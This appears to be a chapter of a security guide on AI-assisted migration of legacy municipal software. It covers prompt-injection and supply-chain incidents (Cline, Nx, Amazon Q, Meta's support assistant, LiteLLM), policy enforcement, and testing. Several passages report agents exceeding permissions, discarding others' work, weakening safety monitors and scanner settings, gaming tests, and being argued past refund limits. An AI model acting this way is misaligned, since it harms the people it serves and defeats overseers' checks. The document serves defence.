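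Google's advisory on its Gemini CLI agent, listed in the public OSV database as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10. According to the copy at Mondoo, a security company, the agent automatically trusted its working folder when run unattended, and a mode that approves every action ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Google's update requires explicit trust of the folder in both attended and unattended runs. The old behaviour would have been particularly risky in a migration, where agents often work unattended on code that nobody has read for years.

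Inspecting code beforehand helps but isn't enough. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which a repository that looked clean misled Claude Code.

### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

None of the following incidents happened during a migration, but they involved coding agents, build workflows and publishing keys, which a migration also uses.

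Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor as an extension. AWS reports in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the extension's build configuration contained an access token with excessive permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it. Johnivan writes in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) that on 13 July the attacker inserted a prompt to wipe data, apparently to expose poor security, and that AWS released it four days later. By some estimates, a million developers could have been at risk.

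AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Without that error the code would have run, because it had passed through the whole release process. The company replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean one.

The attack on Nx did much more harm. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. On 21 August 2025 its developers added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, but a flaw let text in a title run as a command. This stage involved no language model. Someone pointed out the flaw publicly that evening, and the developers removed the workflow from the main branch the next day. But outdated branches still contained it, and on 24 August an attacker used one to steal the team's npm publishing token.

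Malicious versions of Nx appeared two days later. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the company's own account, that they were available for four hours. According to the detailed advisory, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, npm did not remove two related packages until the next morning, almost 12 hours after their release. The packages searched each machine for passwords and keys and posted what they found publicly on GitHub. They also tried to use any AI tools on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help search. Malware can therefore use an assistant that its owner has allowed to read every file.

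Some victims had never used Nx in a project. They were compromised just by opening their editor that evening, because an extension called Nx Console installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number. BeyondMachines reports that the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked material. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers then used stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public. During a migration, such a repository could contain the source code of both the old and new systems.

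The case of Cline, another AI coding assistant, began with prompt injection. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent to sort issue reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that any GitHub user could file a report and that the agent reading it could run shell commands. The agent's job had only limited permissions on GitHub, but it shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later builds, with the nightly release job, which held the publishing keys. An attacker who took over the agent could use the cache to reach those keys.

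The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. The team removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to check its work didn't show the one that was still active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. The version was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

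Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged, which is reasonable for what actually happened. But OpenClaw is itself an autonomous AI agent (The Hacker News, 2026), and whoever held the token could just as easily have published something destructive. Cline calls its own original setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

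Other organisations have made similar mistakes. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) reports that the security company Aikido found vulnerable agents in the build pipelines of at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido also found one in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, which Google fixed within four days. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a comparable weakness in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent. Because researchers found these weaknesses, the reports are evidence of exposure but don't show how often attackers succeed.

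### Harm without an attacker

Agents can misuse their access even without hostile text prompting them to. During the Bun port, some agents set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved work. OpenAI writes that its models sometimes took unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of a user's goal, and that they were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember instructions kept them within their limits for longer. During a migration that runs for days, an agent could lose track of an early instruction such as "don't touch the permissions module".

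Suppose the build fails during the FINES migration because a scanner has flagged font-reader. An agent told to get the build to pass could install a safe version of font-reader, or it could change the scanner's settings so that a warning no longer stops the build. Agents sometimes game their tests in a similar way, but a weakened scanner setting has a longer effect because it also applies to every later change that people make. An agent could also weaken the security of the running system. If the new web page can't reach the database, for example, the agent could fix the error by opening the database to every address on the internet.

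OpenAI also has a system that monitors an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. In October 2026 the company disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An owner should therefore keep the settings of any such monitor where the agent can't change them.

### Who reviews changes to the build?

A migration almost always changes the program and its infrastructure together. FINES needs new build steps, a web server and database settings as well as new code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines how maintainers handle such combined changes. It analyses 26,999 accepted pull requests from June and July 2025, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They came from two collections, AIDev and MOSAIC, and agents wrote all but 2,574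 of them.

About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure. Between 70% and 80% of these altered the build and release workflow. The researchers paired combined changes with code-only changes by the same agent that were similar in size, project type and programming language, and that matched on whether they included tests. They paired human-written changes in a similar way. They then counted "silent" merges, accepted changes with no recorded comment or review from anyone but the author.

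| Authors | Pairs | Silent merges, code only | Silent merges, code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents in MOSAIC | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans in MOSAIC | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In AIDev, maintainers reviewed changes that combined code and infrastructure somewhat more often than code-only changes. In MOSAIC they reviewed the combined changes less often, but with only 80 pairs the difference could be chance (p = 0.052). Adding infrastructure raised the median time to acceptance from 3.5 to 16.6 hours in AIDev and made no significant difference in MOSAIC. In both collections, roughly half of the agents' combined changes were accepted with no recorded review, typically within about half an hour. Those that were reviewed took a median of 50 hours in AIDev and 16 in MOSAIC, so a team trying to finish a migration in weeks has an incentive to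 skip review.

Soualhi and Suleiman also compared agents and people who had no write access to the project. Maintainers reviewed 82.7% of the people's pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for size and other factors, the agents' pull requests had 63.7% lower odds of review. This comparison covers code changes generally, not only those that touch infrastructure. It may also exaggerate the gap, because when a maintainer asks an agent for a change, the agent may submit it from its own account, and GitHub may then list the author as an outsider.

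A maintainer can read a change and accept it without commenting, so a silent merge doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. Soualhi and Suleiman also didn't examine whether any of the changes did harm. Their study covers only accepted changes by agents from mid-2025, and the matching excluded many of the largest, so they warn against applying the delay estimate to rewrites of whole repositories. The evidence is therefore indirect for migrations, which are usually very large and combine code with infrastructure far more often than 4.5% of the time.

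The paper's point about circular checks doesn't depend on these numbers. If a pull request changes the workflow that tests it, a passing result is no longer independent evidence. For example, the agent that silenced the font-reader warning would pass the scan because it had just changed the scanner's settings.

### Limits for each failure

Security engineers start from the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its own task requires. For a migration pipeline, the main limits are these:

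| Failure | Limit | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a file leads the agent to run a harmful command | A disposable machine with no keys and no route to live systems | The agent can still put a flaw in the new code |
| A malicious package sends the source code to a stranger | Connections only to approved addresses | Data can leave through an approved service |
| A thief uses a stolen publishing key | Credentials that expire soon after each release | An attacker inside the release job can still publish |
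| A minor job tampers with files that the release job uses | Separate machines and caches for releases | The approved code may itself be bad |
| The agent weakens a scan or exposes a database | Another person's approval for changes to those settings | The reviewer may miss the change |
| A malicious change enters a release automatically | A person's authorisation for each release | The person may approve without checking |

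GitHub's system for running agents in build jobs combines several of these limits. Its designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with a restricted view of the machine, and a firewall allows it to contact only approved addresses. The agent sends its language model requests to a separate program, which adds the key and passes them on, so the agent doesn't hold the key itself. The system also logs these requests and network traffic from outside the agent's container, which makes the logs harder for the agent to alter.

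The agent can't change the repository directly either. It lists the changes it proposes, and after it finishes, conventional software checks their type, number and content. For instance, a project can limit an agent to three pull requests per run. GitHub then applies the changes that pass in a separate job with its own limited permissions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is a draft standard for this separation of reading and writing.

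Such a system still needs limits on what its agent can read. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) showed that a stranger's public issue could lead GitHub's agent to reveal data from private repositories in the same organisation. A firewall doesn't stop the leak if the agent can post the data on a site it is allowed to use. The FINES agent should therefore have no access to the town's payroll code, and it should work from invented records instead of residents' real ones, which would also remove the residents' free text from the test data.

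Network restrictions need adjusting for a migration because the agent has to install packages and look up documentation. The town could direct it to an internal server that supplies approved packages and copies of the documents it needs. This slows the work when the agent needs something new, but it gives someone a chance to look at the package.

Cline and Nx have both stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The registry now accepts their releases only from each project's own build workflow, which proves its identity and receives temporary permission to publish. Under this arrangement, the thief who used Cline's token eight days after the clean-up would have had no token to use. The arrangement wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the workflow during a release, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second form of identification. The malicious Nx packages lacked signed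 build records, which helped the Nx team recognise them, but npm still installed them.

AWS largely restricts its migration service to changing resources that the service created and labelled, which should prevent a mistaken command from altering an older database. AWS also has separate permission policies for running transformations and requesting security reviews, so an owner doesn't have to give one account both rights.

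The right to write code should be separate from the right to approve or release it. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for any change to workflow or deployment folders and require approval from someone other than the author. Attackers target these files even where no agent is involved. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), the security company Socket found that more than 500 GitHub accounts had been adding workflows that steal credentials since 7 October. In the parking office, the agent could write to its own branch, an engineer could approve the code, and someone outside the migration team could control the scanner settings and the release key. If the town has only one programmer, it could ask its hosting company or a neighbouring town to control the settings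 and key.

People who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. Gumbley and Ryan call this approval fatigue, and it is a good reason to isolate the agent instead of asking an engineer to confirm each command. On a disposable machine with no access keys, the agent can compile and test overnight without asking for approval. The engineer then has time to read the few changes that affect permissions, build settings and releases.

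## When the new system itself contains an AI agent

Once an agent has finished translating FINES, the town can withdraw the agent's access and run an ordinary program. Some owners instead replace the old program with an agent that does its work, such as deciding claims. That agent may then read messages from the public for as long as the system is in use.

### A refund limit in code and in a prompt

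Suppose the parking office has another COBOL program, REFUND, for residents who have paid a fine by mistake. A clerk enters the notice number and the amount, and the program refuses anything over $200:

```cobol
IF REFUND-AMOUNT > 200
    MOVE "REFUSED" TO REFUND-STATUS
END-IF
```

The town replaces REFUND with a web chat. A language model reads each resident's message and can use a payment tool. Its instructions include "Never refund more than $200." Most requests will probably have the same outcome as before, but the limit now works differently.

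REFUND always gives the same answer to the same request, whereas a model's answer can vary. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had three models serve simulated airline customers, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63% of attempts, but in all four attempts on only 34% of the tasks. The same request could therefore end differently from one attempt to the next, though not every failure involved a broken rule.

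The old program also kept commands separate from data. It read the clerk's entry as a number, and no number could change the limit. The model does not separate the two, which leaves it open to prompt injection. A resident may even get past the limit without a technical trick, just by arguing with the model.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop. The agents' instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Another model played a customer who had paid by credit card, wanted the refund sent to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the shop's agent, tried to send the refund to PayPal despite the rules.

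With ordinary customers, Sonnet followed all the shop's rules in 93% of tasks and GPT-5 in 92%. On 17 tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, Sonnet's rate fell to 24% and GPT-5's to 71%. Not every violation gave the customer what they wanted, since Sonnet carried out the forbidden request in 29% of cases and GPT-5 in 4%. Newer models may well resist such requests better, but the town would have to test them on its own rules.

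The town has also lost its complete record of how it decides. Anyone who could read COBOL could list every condition that REFUND checked. The new instructions determine only part of the model's behaviour, and the rest comes from its training. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful. An auditor who reads only the instructions won't find a tendency like that.

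### When Meta's assistant reset passwords

In March 2026 Meta moved account recovery from its human support staff to an AI support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions spread on Telegram for getting the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* puts the number of affected accounts between 17 April and 31 May at 20,225. They included the Obama White House's old account.

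Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) concludes that the assistant could apparently change email addresses and passwords without enough checks on who was asking. Meta said it had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost their accounts the next day. The public reports don't show which checks Meta had put in code and which it had left to the model.

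A separate identity check also has to be hard to fool. Malwarebytes reports that attackers got past Meta's enhanced security too, apparently by using deepfake videos made from their victims' Instagram pictures.

### What an agent can do better

Fixed rules work badly when a request doesn't fit the form. Suppose a resident writes that she paid the same fine twice, once with a card she has since cancelled, and that she has lost the notice. REFUND needs a notice number, so a clerk has to search for it. A model can read the letter, find both payments and work out what the town owes her. If she is owed $240, REFUND rejects the refund even though it is plainly due, while an agent could collect the evidence and pass the case to a supervisor.

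Agents have also become better at such work. For the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic used newer models, let the shopkeeper see what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes. Staff could still trick the shopkeeper, so the improvement was greater with honest customers.

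A human clerk can also be talked into an exception, but the REFUND program enforced the limit whatever the clerk decided. The town can still have a program enforce the limit and give the clerk's role to the model.

### Letting the model propose and code decide

In this design, the model reads the message and proposes a notice number and an amount. An ordinary function then decides whether to pay:

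```python
def refund(resident, notice_number, amount):
    notice = db.find(notice_number)
    if notice.owner != resident:
        return "refused"
    if amount <= 0:
        return "refused"
    if notice.refunded + amount > min(notice.paid, 200):
        return "refused"
    pay(notice.original_card, amount)
    notice.record_refund(amount)
```

The function takes the value of `resident` from the login rather than from the model's output, so a user can't impersonate another resident by persuading the model. It adds earlier refunds to the new one because otherwise a resident could ask for $150 three times. REFUND didn't do this, but a clerk would probably have noticed the third request. The money can go only to the card that paid the fine.

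Kamath and colleagues added comparable checks to their shop. Before every action, software compared it with the shop's rules, the earlier actions and the customer's records. Both models then followed the rules in every task, including those with dishonest customers. This is not very surprising, because the software blocked exactly the violations that the researchers counted. It would not have stopped a violation of a rule that nobody had encoded. The checks didn't make Sonnet less helpful, as it completed 80% of the ordinary tasks within the rules, compared with 77% without the checks.

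Palumbo and colleagues also treat the agent as untrusted and check each action before it happens, usually in less than a millisecond. In the airline tests, their rules raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed on all four attempts from 34% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of four tasks out of 50, which could be due to chance or to a rule blocking a legitimate action. The method works only if the rules are right and every action passes through the check.

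The town could restrict the model further. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "action selector", in which the model only matches each request to an action from a fixed list and never sees the results. Hostile text in a record then can't reach the model. But the agent can't compare two payments to find a duplicate, and it rejects any request the developers didn't foresee. That would remove much of the reason for using a model, so this design suits simple account queries better than disputed refunds.

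### Promises and required explanations

Even when code controls an agent's payments, the agent can still tell people things that are untrue. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out eight duties for a retailer's refund agent. Code can enforce several of them, such as identifying the customer and paying exactly the authorised amount. The last duty, to reply only with statements that the records support, is much harder to enforce. Palumbo and colleagues tested rules for blocking harmful actions caused by prompt injection. The attacks that still worked involved the agent's final reply, which the rules didn't cover.

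An incorrect reply can cost the owner money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. If the parking agent promises $500, the `refund` function will block the payment, but the resident may still have a claim against the town. The town could use ordinary code to write every sentence that states a decision or an amount.

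When a model has to write the reply, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest removing the customer's original message once the system has turned it into a request, so that hidden instructions in the message can't influence the reply's wording.

Some rules require the agent to explain something or obtain consent, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that checks on individual actions miss many of these. In *CXBench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% of runs also met all the requirements for how to get there. One requirement was to tell a bank customer where to send written confirmation of an error. The 13.8% is approximate because a language model judged many of the requirements, and it agreed with a human expert on 88% of a set of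 examples used to develop it.

In the normal version of that test, the agent drafts a request and ordinary code submits it after the customer confirms the details. Yu and colleagues also scored GPT-5.4 when it could submit requests itself, and the share of fully compliant runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from rules about submission. With those rules excluded from scoring, the share was 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference from 20.8%. Keeping submission in code therefore ensured that customers confirmed the details but didn't noticeably improve the agent's explanations.

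Even a confirmation rule can depend on the agent to record approval accurately. In Kamath and colleagues' shop, the agent recorded a customer's approval by calling a tool, and the checking software relied on that record. An agent that called the tool before the customer approved would have passed the check. A button that the resident presses is better evidence of approval.

Another model can check the parts of a conversation that code can't judge. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns written policies into step-by-step workflows and uses a second model to guide the agent through them. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the agent succeeded on all four attempts at an average of 62% of tasks, up from 42%.

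But a supervising model is a poor substitute for a fixed limit. Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

### A model is a dependency too

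REFUND depended on a compiler and a mainframe, which changed slowly, but the new system depends on a model. If the town downloads the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can keep the same model for years, but it has to run the hardware. If the town rents a hosted model, the provider can replace or withdraw that model.

Changing the model can weaken the system without affecting the results of the usual tests. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 reached the right result in 64.2% of tasks and the older GPT-4o mini in 62.5%. But GPT-5.4 also followed the required process in 25 of the 120 tasks, compared with three for GPT-4o mini. An owner who switched to the older model to save money and tested only the results would hardly notice a difference. The town should choose a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and repeat its tests with dishonest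 customers before switching to another version.

The agent also needs software around the model. An agent framework, such as LangChain, connects the model to its tools and stored conversations. A model gateway, such as LiteLLM, lets a program use models from several companies through one interface, and often holds the keys for all of them. The agent may also use MCP tool servers, for example to send email. The town's list of components should include the model and these servers along with its packages.

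### Flaws in LangChain, LiteLLM and MCP software

| Component | Affected versions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain (`langchain-core`) | Before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 until 1.2.5 | Update to 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Install 1.83.0 and replace exposed keys |
| mcp-remote | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Update to 0.1.16 |
| postmark-mcp | From 1.0.16 | Remove it |

LangChain can save its objects as text, marked with the key `lc`, and rebuild them later. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that two of the saving functions didn't neutralise this key when it appeared in a user's data, so LangChain could treat that data as one of its own objects when loading it. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The affected versions in the table come from AhnLab's *LangChain Security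 Update Advisory (CVE-2025-68664)*. The flaw is a conventional programming mistake, not a weakness of language models, but here too the system failed to keep untrusted data separate from what it trusted.

The LiteLLM attack targeted the package itself. On 24 March 2026, PyPI carried two releases containing code that stole credentials and installed a backdoor, as Schaumann (2026) warned the oss-security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, whereas the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part. PyPI blocked the package within hours.

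LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build workflow, according to their statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the rebuilt release process, with isolated environments, that produced the clean version.

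The program mcp-remote connects an AI application to MCP servers on other machines. During login, the server sends it a web address, and a malicious server could include an operating-system command in that address. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) records the flaw. The security company JFrog investigated it and showed that a server could run any command on a Windows user's machine. Users were at risk if they connected to an untrusted server, even if the agent never used one of its tools.

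The postmark-mcp package imitated a tool server from Postmark, which delivers email for businesses. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the impostor published 15 versions to build trust, then added code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) places the change in version 1.0.16. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had copied a legitimate project and added a single line. Koi Security points out that an agent wouldn't notice, because the tool still reported each message as sent.

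Because of these cases, the town should run its `refund` function as a separate service that holds the only copy of the payment key and verifies each resident's login itself. If the function ran in the same process as a compromised gateway, the attacker's code could take the key and make payments without calling the function. With a separate service, a malicious component on the agent's side could still leak residents' messages or propose false refunds, but it couldn't exceed the limit or send the money to a stranger's card.

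## Tests, review and proof as evidence about the new code

The parking office's `refund` function limits payments only if its code is correct, as with every protection in a migrated program. An owner can gather eight kinds of evidence that the code is correct. The first four in the table come from running the program on particular inputs, and the next three come from examining the code. The last, a formal proof, covers every input within stated limits, but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

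| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited tests | The new program does what earlier programmers thought worth checking | Most attacks |
| Tests that record old behaviour | It gives the old answers to the recorded inputs | Other inputs, and faults in the old answers |
| Running old and new side by side | It agrees with the old program on many real requests | Rare or hostile requests, and faults both programs share |
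| Fuzzing | A huge number of generated inputs caused no crash or mismatch | Wrong results that look normal |
| Static analysis | The code contains no pattern that the tool's rules forbid | Rules particular to the owner |
| Human review | An informed person saw no problem | Whatever that person didn't read closely |
| Review by other agents | A model read all the code and saw no problem | Mistakes the model would also make as author |
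| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input within the limits | Properties nobody stated, and false assumptions |

### A judge for both programs

The old program's tests are the easiest evidence to obtain, but many can't run on the new program because they call internal functions that it doesn't have. Anthropic's July 2026 migration guide therefore begins with what it calls a judge, a set of tests that runs the same way on both programs and is used to determine when the migration is finished. Claude sorts the existing tests into those that use the program from outside, as a user would, and those that depend on its internals. It rewrites the first group to run on either version, and other agents check that the rewriting hasn't made any of these tests easier to pass.

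The team then checks the tests by running them on the original program and on a deliberately broken copy. The original has to pass, because otherwise the tests don't match its behavior. The broken copy has to fail, because an empty test would pass both.

The broken copy shows only whether the tests detect the kind of fault the team put in it. Breaking the sum that adds late fees, for example, shows whether they detect bad arithmetic. To find out whether the tests protect residents, the town would have to break the program's protections one at a time, for example by removing a permission check or pasting a surname into a query. If the permit program has eight protections and the tests detect the loss of only three, an agent could drop any of the other five and still pass. Anthropic's guide doesn't tell teams to break security checks in this step, but doing so would add little work.

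### Two migrations without a ready-made judge

Bun's developers already had a large test suite, written in neither the old code's language nor the new code's. Most owners of old software don't have one. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no such suite when he moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. Building a release took about eight minutes per platform in Python and takes about two seconds in TypeScript.

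Krieger had Claude write a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Any change in behaviour counted as a bug. A separate agent worked on each failing scenario, and the process repeated until all seven passed. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, repairing whatever failed. According to Anthropic, this caught small faults that any list of scenarios would have missed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, discarding the code from the first two runs and improving the rules after each of them.

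This is good evidence that the tool still does its job, but weaker evidence that it is secure, since the guide mentions no scenario with a hostile user. That may be reasonable for an internal tool, but seven scenarios drawn from normal use would not be enough for a public web page.

Mistral had a harder problem, because the 40,000 lines of Fortran it was migrating had no tests and no central documentation. Its engineers built a comparison system before letting agents translate any code. They made the Fortran program save its state at chosen points, and built a test framework that loaded those snapshots into the C++ version. The two programs had to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers considered critical. In one run the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, so the C++ module had to produce the same number from the same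 starting state.

Intermediate values make faults easier to locate and let a team test one module before the rest exists, but the agents still needed a person's help. In Mistral's second attempt, planner, coder, tester and reviewer agents worked on each module without human involvement and stalled on bugs they couldn't fix. In the third, a person ran the coder, tester and reviewer one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck.

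A business system could use the same technique for permissions. The old program would record each decision to allow or refuse a request, and the new program would have to reach the same decisions from the same state. This would catch a lost check even if it didn't affect the final output. It wouldn't help with FINES, which made no such decisions.

### Agreement copies the old faults too

Characterisation tests record what an old program does, right or wrong. Osmani recommends writing them before agents change code of mixed quality. Agents may work more freely in that code once its owner has also reviewed their first changes.

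Such tests can preserve flaws as well as features. For example, a programmer in 1994 might have given FINES a testing shortcut that prints every unpaid fine in town when someone enters notice number 00000000. Nobody minded, because only clerks could reach the terminal. If the new web page refused that number, a side-by-side comparison would report an error, and an agent told to remove every difference would restore the shortcut, which anyone on the internet could then use.

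Mistral's Fortran program could have hidden similar faults. In Fortran 77, a misspelled variable name silently creates a new variable, so a typing mistake can produce a wrong number for decades. A corrected C++ version would fail a test that compared its output with the old number. The team therefore needs a list of intended differences, with a reason for each and the name of the person who approved it. If an agent can add to the list by itself, it can record its own mistakes as intended differences.

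The owner can get broader evidence than recorded tests provide by running the old and new programs on copies of live requests, as long as the trial copy can't send real payments or letters. If the programs give matching results on *n* randomly chosen requests, the owner can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than about 3/*n* of such requests, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 5%. After 30,000 matching look-ups, that limit is one in 10,000. But the calculation applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses requests deliberately and may need only one that works.

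### Tests for what must not happen

The town also needs tests that send requests the server should refuse. The four Python tests below are for the new FINES page and assume that residents log in. The web server returns 200 when a request succeeds, 400 when the request is malformed, 403 when the user isn't allowed to see the page and 404 when the page doesn't exist.

```python
def test_owner_sees_the_fine(site):
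    page = site.look_up(user="adams", notice="20481977")
    assert page.status == 200 and "$60" in page.text

def test_other_resident_does_not(site):
    page = site.look_up(user="baker", notice="20481977")
    assert page.status == 403 and "$60" not in page.text

def test_bad_numbers_are_refused(site):
    for text in ["", "1234567", "123456789", "' OR '1'='1"]:
        assert site.look_up(user="adams", notice=text).status == 400

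def test_old_shortcut_is_gone(site):
    assert site.look_up(user="adams", notice="00000000").status == 404
```

The first test is necessary because a page that refused everyone would pass the other three. The second checks the response for the amount as well as the status, since a faulty page could return a refusal status and still include the data. All four should send their requests straight to the server, because an attacker can bypass a browser form that accepts only digits.

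The old program would fail some of these tests because it has no logins and still has the shortcut, so they belong in a separate suite that only the new program must pass. The team can still check that these tests work by deliberately breaking the new program. For example, if the team deletes the comparison between the notice's owner and the logged-in user, the second test should fail. The rules have to come from people who know how the office works, or from the settings of the system that used to enforce them.

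### Fuzzing and static analysis

A fuzzer can try far more inputs than anyone could write by hand, but it needs a way to recognise wrong results. Crashes are easy to recognise. In a migration, the old program also supplies an expected answer for every input, although comparing the two programs will not reveal faults they share.

Neither method detects that Baker can read Adams's fine on a page the old system didn't have. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules of how a program should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them. The simplest worked best, so an owner can try this without building an elaborate system of agents. If the owner writes the rule down, an ordinary fuzzer could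 also check, after every generated request, that each notice on the page belongs to the logged-in user.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover paths that no test reaches. General-purpose scanners did poorly on Chang's translations, with CodeQL missing about 70% of the vulnerable ones. A migration team can do better with a few narrow rules of its own. If the rulebook says that every database query must be parameterised, a script can search all the translated files for queries built by joining pieces of text. The script can't check who is allowed to see which fines, but it applies its rule the same way to every file.

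### Human review and the trouble with counting reverts

The developers in Chang's experiment had only eight translations to read, and their judgments were about as accurate as random guessing. AI agents give reviewers much more code to review. If a firm's developers start using agents and submit twice as many pull requests, but the share that the firm later reverts stays the same, the firm might conclude that its reviewers are keeping up.

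The steady share of reverted changes would be mildly reassuring about faults that people notice, although twice as many changes would still mean twice as many reverts. It would reveal little about security, because people revert a change after seeing it cause trouble, and a missing permission check causes none until someone abuses it. The pasted surname query in the permit program could run for years without a complaint. Teams also often repair a flaw instead of reverting the change that introduced it, particularly if later work depends on that change. Bun's team repaired 19 regressions without reverting its million-line port, so none of them would appear in a count of reverts.

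An owner can measure reviewers more directly by planting flaws in a copy of the code. Suppose engineers plant 10 flaws, and the reviewers find 6 of them along with 12 real ones. If the reviewers also caught 60% of the real flaws, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20, and 8 remain. This estimate will be too low if the real flaws are subtler than the planted ones, as they may well be, but it is still more useful than knowing that two people approved the code.

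Reviewers will do better with less to read. Osmani's plan concentrates human attention on sensitive areas, such as permissions, where the agent works with a person at every step or not at all. Elsewhere, the agent's freedom depends on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily the team could see and undo it. Osmani warns against relying on the model's own confidence to decide how much freedom it gets.

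### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

Agents can read every line, which no person did in the Bun port. Anthropic gives each reviewing agent a separate context, so that it doesn't see the reasoning of the code's author, and requires the reviewer to name the rule behind every objection. Its guide also recommends smaller models for translation and larger ones for review. These measures help, but models from one company may have learned to make the same mistakes.

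A made-up example shows the cost. Translated code contains 100 flaws, and a reviewing agent misses 30 of them. If a second agent's misses had nothing to do with the first's, the two together would miss 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9. But perhaps the model handles 20 of the flaws badly and misses each of them 90% of the time, while it misses the other 80 only 15% of the time. One reviewer still misses 30 on average. Two reviewers running the same model then miss:

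20 × 0.9² + 80 × 0.15² = 16.2 + 1.8 = 18

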